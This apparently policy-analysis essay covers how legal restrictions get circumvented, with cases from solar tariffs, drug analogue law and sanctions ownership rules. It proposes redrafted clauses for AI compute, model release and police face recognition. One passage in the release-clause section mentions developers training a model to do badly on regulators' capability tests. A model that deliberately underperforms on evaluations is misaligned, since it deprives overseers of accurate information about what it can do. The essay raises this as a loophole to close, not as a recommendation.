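In April 2022, at the request of the American manufacturer Auxin Solar, the U.S. Department of Commerce began to investigate whether companies were finishing Chinese solar cells and panels in Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam to avoid duties. The investigation took about sixteen months, although the statute sets a target of 300 days where practicable. The department found that five of the eight companies it examined were circumventing the duties and three were not. In three of the countries, it also counted companies as circumventing if they had not answered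 its questions. A presidential proclamation had already suspended the duties on imports from the four countries until June 2024, to give American importers time to find other suppliers. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Commerce Finds Circumvention in Solar Cell Supply* reports that the finding did not cover cells made in the four countries and assembled into panels in a fifth.

Production had meanwhile grown elsewhere. The International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, gives these figures for American imports of solar cells and panels, here in megawatts of generating capacity:

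| Country | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 232 | 2,049 | 2,297 |
| Indonesia | 499 | 522 | 1,804 |
| Laos | 0 | 0.04 | 1,908 |

The combined total from India, Indonesia and Laos rose about eightfold, and by 2025 they supplied roughly two-thirds of American solar imports, worth $4.5 billion (pv magazine usa, *Commerce sets preliminary anti-dumping duties on solar imports*, 2026). American manufacturers accused companies of moving production there (TaiyangNews, *India, Indonesia, Laos Solar Imports Face High US CVD Rates*). Some of the growth may be ordinary investment, and most of India's came before June 2024, when the suspension was due to end. But Laos went from nothing to nearly 2,000 megawatts within two years. In November 2026, four and a half years after the first inquiry began, the Commerce Department ordered duties on all three countries (Law360, *Commerce Orders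 India, Indonesia, Laos Solar Cell Duties*).

Importers also objected to the solar investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Circumvention Inquiry into Solar Imports* (2023) describes the investigation as controversial, including in Congress, partly because it created uncertainty about tariffs.

### Drugs: a similar molecule or a whole class

Drug makers can get around a list of banned drugs by changing one part of a listed molecule. Under the US Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, a new substance meant for human consumption is treated as banned if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug and it has, or the seller claims or intends it to have, similar effects. Prosecutors can therefore act before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) lists the substance, but they have to prove the similarity again in each trial, often against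 a chemist testifying for the defense.

The main objection to a "substantially similar" test is vagueness. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges because chemists disagreed about whether the drug was substantially similar to a banned one, so the defendants had no fair warning. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the seller knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

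In February 2018, the DEA replaced this comparison for fentanyl with a temporary ban on a whole class of substances. The order lists five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and bans any substance that results from one or more of them. A chemist can tell from the structure alone whether a substance is in the class. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that law enforcement encounters with these substances fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. The ban probably contributed, but China, then a leading source, also banned the class in May 2019. Sellers still had other opioids to sell. American deaths involving synthetic opioids more than doubled between 2018 and 2022, mostly because of ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal without a prescription. Nitazenes, opioids with a different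 structure, also began to appear.

A class-wide ban also covers substances that nobody has tested. Government tests found that some members of the class had little or no opioid effect, and at least one blocks opioids, as the overdose antidote naloxone does.

### Sanctions: adding up the shares

The US Treasury's 50 percent rule, the model for the Affiliates Rule, extends financial sanctions to any company at least half owned by sanctioned people, even if the company is not on a sanctions list. In 2014 the Treasury made clear that the stakes of different sanctioned owners are added together, so two of them can no longer avoid the rule by each owning 25% of a company. Much of the rule's appeal is that banks can automate the calculation.

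But both rules measure shares and ignore control, as Kharon notes. The Treasury seems to have found a test based on shares alone insufficient when it negotiated with the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska. In January 2019 it lifted sanctions on the aluminium producer Rusal and its parent, En+, after Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in En+ from about 70% to below 45%. It also insisted on limits to his voting rights and on independent directors, which would have been unnecessary if a stake below half guaranteed a loss of control.

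### Nine drafting choices

Each of the following choices closes a route that people have used around AI restrictions or could easily use, and each has a cost.

| Drafting choice | Route it closes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target by function, with a measurable floor | New names and slightly altered products | Someone has to run the tests |
| Cover affiliates and ultimate parents | Subsidiaries and sister companies | Sellers have to trace ownership |
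| Forbid requesting, receiving and assisting as well as operating | Searches by a neighbouring agency or contractor | Officials may receive useful information that they cannot act on |
| Attach duties to outputs and remote use | Rented chips; a match sent by email | Firms that only run the machines have to check their customers |
| Require flow-down clauses | Resellers and partners | Longer contracts, and monitoring to back them up |
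| Let an agency update thresholds quickly | Products redesigned to fit a limit | Less certainty for companies and less control for legislators |
| Publish exemptions and contracts | Private changes to a public promise | Loss of commercial and military secrets |
| Set review dates | Outdated limits; waiting for a temporary rule to end | Another round of lobbying at each review |
| Provide inspection and penalties | Evasion | Money, staff and some loss of privacy |

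A functional definition and a numerical floor work better together than alone. The Analogue Act depends on a functional comparison, so defendants can plausibly claim they could not tell what it covered. The 2023 chip rule depended on numerical limits, and the H20 stayed under them while running models about as well as the chip it replaced. A rule could instead cover any chip that exceeds a TPP limit or that generates text from a named model faster than a set rate. Trade law's factors would also help a rule cover replacement products. Veritone's Track differs technically from face recognition, but it has similar buyers and, for following people through video, a similar use.

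The legal effect of an exemption also depends on its wording. A rule that "applies to chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more" restricts the same products as one that "does not apply to chips with a TPP below 2,400". But on the appeals court's reasoning in the two steel cases, an anti-avoidance clause could extend only the first rule to the H20. The second would expressly exclude the chip, and an official could not override that exclusion. Drafters should expressly exclude an activity only when they want to guarantee that it is lawful.

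The Deripaska negotiations and the Deans Knight case both suggest that ownership rules should test for control as well as the percentage of shares held. A rule might cover any company in which restricted owners hold at least half the shares, and any other company whose board or business they can direct. Sellers can check the percentage quickly, and the control test lets a regulator pursue an arrangement such as the 49% stake. A seller that made reasonable enquiries should not be liable for failing to discover a secret agreement between shareholders.

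Maine's face recognition statute already has most of the necessary verbs, but adding "assist" would extend it to a fire marshal who searches on a detective's behalf. BIS's January 2026 conditions for H200 licences offer a model for restricting remote use. They require the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant to list remote users who are in China, Russia or any of six other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

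A flow-down clause is more useful if the developer can enforce it directly against the final customer, and if each reseller must tell the developer who that customer is. Without the second term, a developer is in the position Anthropic was in with the Pentagon. Anthropic's partners had agreed to the limits, but Anthropic could not detect a breach.

Drug law has a procedure that lets an agency act quickly while remaining accountable. A temporary DEA listing takes effect quickly but expires after two years, or three with an extension, unless the government makes it permanent through a slower procedure. An AI agency could likewise change a threshold on 30 days' notice and then have a year to justify the change publicly. This would let it respond to a redesigned chip in weeks without gaining unlimited power to rewrite the law.

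If a restriction has an expiry date, companies can wait for it to end, and the legislature has to vote again to keep it, as Congress had to do repeatedly for the fentanyl ban. Companies gain nothing by waiting if the restriction instead has a review date and stays in force until the legislature has reviewed and changed it. Exemptions need earlier reviews because people may start adapting to qualify for them at once.

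Publication matters most for company pledges, because outsiders cannot otherwise learn that a contract has replaced the public terms. A special contract reportedly did this for Israel's cloud services. If a military contract has to stay secret, an inspector with clearance could confirm each year that it contains the promised limits.

### A weak compute clause, redrafted

The three clauses below and their replacements are illustrations, not quoted law. A lawyer would add definitions, and the numbers are starting points for debate.

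The original compute clause reads:

> No company may rent more than 1,000 advanced AI chips at one data centre to a customer headquartered in a restricted country.

A customer could sign through its Singapore subsidiary or use a reseller. It could rent 900 chips at each of two sites, wait for faster chips, or keep the same thousand running for years. A redraft could read:

> 1. Without a licence, no provider may supply a restricted customer, directly or through others, with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power at any time, or more than 30 billion TPP-hours in any 12 months.
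> 2. The provider must add together all the computing power that it and its affiliates supply to the customer and the customer's affiliates, at every site in this country or abroad.
> 3. A restricted customer is a company that has its headquarters in a restricted country, has an ultimate parent with its headquarters in one, or is controlled in practice by companies from one. The term includes anyone acting for such a company.
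> 4. A provider must identify the ultimate parent of every customer that uses more than 1,200,000 TPP, report it to the agency, and require its resellers to do the same.
> 5. The agency may change these figures on 30 days' notice. A change expires after a year unless the agency confirms it after public comment.

The limit on TPP at any one time is the one BIS set in November 2026. A TPP-hour is one unit of TPP used for one hour, which a provider can calculate from its bills. The new limit on TPP-hours prevents a customer from making up for fewer chips by using them for longer. A customer using the full 12,000,000 TPP would reach the new limit after 2,500 hours, or about 15 weeks. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 44 billion TPP-hours, so a single provider could no longer supply a run of that size without a licence. Paragraph 2 would also replace BIS's test for linked data centres, since it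 counts all sites whether or not a network joins them.

A customer could still rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers, at least to run finished models. The reports under paragraph 4 would let the agency notice this if the customer gave its real name. Providers that use only Chinese chips would be out of reach.

The clause would also catch harmless work. If a Chinese carmaker's European subsidiary ran 250 H100s all year on crash simulations, it would use about 35 billion TPP-hours and need a licence. The clause has no exemption for recommender systems either, so ByteDance would need a licence to recommend videos. The agency could grant a published licence for such uses and ask for evidence that the chips are used for nothing else. In the United States, the clause would probably need a new statute, because it covers chips that nobody exports.

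### A weak release clause, redrafted

The original reads:

> A developer must publish a safety report when it makes a new frontier model generally available.

The developer could call the release "experimental", limit it to partners, use the model only inside the company, or decide that the model is not "frontier". It could also keep improving an old model and never release a "new" one. Even if the clause applied, a one-page report would satisfy it. A redraft could read:

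A restriction could require a developer to file a safety report with the agency before anyone uses a covered model for anything except building or testing it. Under this rule, the developer must publish the report, without details that would help an attacker, by the day anyone outside the company gets access, paid or free. A model is covered if it scores above the agency's published floor on tests the agency chooses, or if its training took more than 10^25 operations, including the training of any model it was built from, whoever carried it out. The report must give the results of those tests, run with the tools and computing time that users will have. The developer must file a new report before it releases changes that have raised any score by more than a tenth since the last report. Access for outside testers does not count as use if they pay nothing, the testing lasts no more than 60 days,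 and the developer gives the agency a list of the testers.

Paragraph 2 combines the thresholds in existing model laws with a test of ability. The test should catch a strong model made cheaply by distillation, and the compute threshold applies even if the developer's testing is poor. Counting the earlier model's training closes the gap that would let one company train a model to just below a threshold and another continue training it. In paragraph 4, the words "since the last report" prevent a developer from avoiding a report by splitting one large improvement into small ones. Without them, ten updates that each raised a score by 9% would more than double it without a new report.

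Some developers would still avoid the restriction. One could train its model to do badly on the agency's tests, or stop just below the floor. The agency could make deliberate failure harder by keeping its test questions secret, but developers would then find it harder to know in advance whether the clause covered them. A developer in a country without the rule could also publish its model's weights, and anyone could download them.

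The clause would wrongly cover many small projects. Suppose a university group downloads a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, then trains it further on 1,000 questions about crop diseases. The group would have to file a report on a model it did not design. It could rely on the original developer's report, but that might no longer be accurate, because further training can remove a model's safeguards. A reasonable compromise would let the group file one page describing its changes and the results of a few repeated safety tests.

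### A weak deployment clause, redrafted

The original reads:

> Police departments may not use facial recognition in criminal investigations.

It leaves out sheriffs, fire marshals and intelligence centres, and it does not clearly forbid asking one of them for a result. It also leaves out software that follows people by their clothes, and searches that begin as a hunt for a missing person. A redraft could read:

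A restriction on remote identification could bar public bodies, and anyone acting for them, from operating, buying or requesting it, helping another person carry it out, or using its results. It would define remote identification as using software to name a person from images of their body or clothing, or to link sightings of one person from two or more cameras, but would exclude checking the identity of a person who has agreed to the check. A public body that received a result it did not request would have to log it within five days and could use it only with a judge's permission. Public bodies could carry out or request a search for a missing person if they logged the case first, but would need a judge's permission to use the result for any other purpose. They would have to publish their contracts for such searches, and each contract would have to apply these rules to the supplier and its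 subcontractors. An independent auditor could inspect logs and staff messages, anyone affected by a breach could sue immediately, and no court could admit a result obtained in breach.

Paragraph 3 would cover New Orleans officers who received alerts from a private camera network, and a detective who sends out a flier hoping somebody will run a search on it. Paragraph 4 removes the incentive to open a missing-person file on a suspect. A detective could still phone a friend in another force, get a name and record it as an anonymous tip. A city could not apply the clause to federal agents on its streets.

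The clause would also delay some justified investigations. If an assault victim found her attacker through a public face-search website and gave his name to the police, the police would need a judge's permission to act on it. The same would apply if a shop's software followed a thief between two cameras and the owner handed over the result. A judge on call could rule on the request within hours, but a small town may not have one. Software that blurs bystanders' faces would remain legal, because it neither names anyone nor links sightings.

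### Enforcement capacity

Even a well-worded restriction needs inspectors to enforce it. A CSIS study of the January 2025 chip rules found that BIS relied heavily on buyers to report how much computing power they had already received. A buyer that had used up its allowance could order through another company, and the exporter would not normally see the resale. CSIS described export controls as "speed bumps" and doubted that BIS could track nearly every advanced chip in the world. BIS has since abandoned most of those rules, but the redrafted compute clause has the same weakness because it depends on customers being honest about who owns them.

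A small agency could enforce more by borrowing two methods from trade law. First, it could rely on complaints from industry. The Commerce Department started only about 14% of its circumvention inquiries itself, and most of the rest came from interested parties such as Auxin, which had the motive and industry knowledge to bring a complaint. A cloud company that turned away a customer would similarly have good reason to report a rival that accepted it. Second, the agency could penalize companies for withholding information, as the department did when it ruled against solar companies that did not answer its questions. An AI regulator could presume that a provider had exceeded the limit if it refused to show its records. That presumption would be fair grounds for refusing a licence, but not for sending someone to prison.

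### Proof of intent

Few executives explain a workaround as openly as Veritone's did, so a rule that requires proof of motive will catch few people. The Commerce Department instead judges the product and the effect of the trade.

A company that did what the regulator wanted, as Nvidia arguably did when it designed the H20 to stay under a limit, could also fail a test of motive. An anti-avoidance clause therefore needs a stated purpose. Canadian courts have to work out the purpose of a tax provision, and MacDonald writes that this has become more complex, partly because lawmakers often change the law without much explanation. A court applying such a clause to the H20 would also have had trouble identifying the purpose, since BIS gave more than one aim for the 2023 rule.

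Penalties could follow the same division. An arrangement that defeats the restriction's stated purpose could lose its licence or legal effect whatever the motive, while criminal penalties could apply only to people who knew they were breaking the rule. The Sanders–Casar bill does not make this distinction.

### Fair notice

Companies need to know which rules are in force, and this is sometimes unclear even when the text is precise. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters had to ask the agency whether the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, which should remove much of the doubt. An agency that suspends a rule should, on the same day, list what remains in force.

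An agency can also reduce the unfairness of a broad clause by giving companies a binding answer before they make a deal, and by applying any wider interpretation only to later deals. Both protections make avoidance easier. A company that can ask in advance exactly how far it may go will go that far. Notice gives people time to stock up, and solar importers had two years of it. BIS allowed far less time in November 2026, such as 30 days for qualifying shipments already in transit.

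### Rules that a rival does not share

However well a restriction is drafted, it does not bind countries that have not adopted it. China cooperated with the fentanyl ban from 2019, but trafficking still shifted towards ordinary fentanyl made in Mexico. Solar production appeared in Laos before the United States had collected duties on Laos's neighbours. American rules on chips reach unusually far because producing almost any advanced chip depends on American technology. CSIS warns that this leverage will last only as long as the technological lead does, and recommends working with allies.

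How much activity abroad weakens a restriction depends on the kind of restriction. A deployment rule is the least affected. If Riverton bans its police from using face recognition, the ban protects people from face recognition by Riverton's police whatever the rest of the world does. A compute rule holds as long as the countries that share it control the supply of chips. A release rule is the most exposed, because a single developer abroad can publish the weights of a comparable model, and people in the regulated country can download them.
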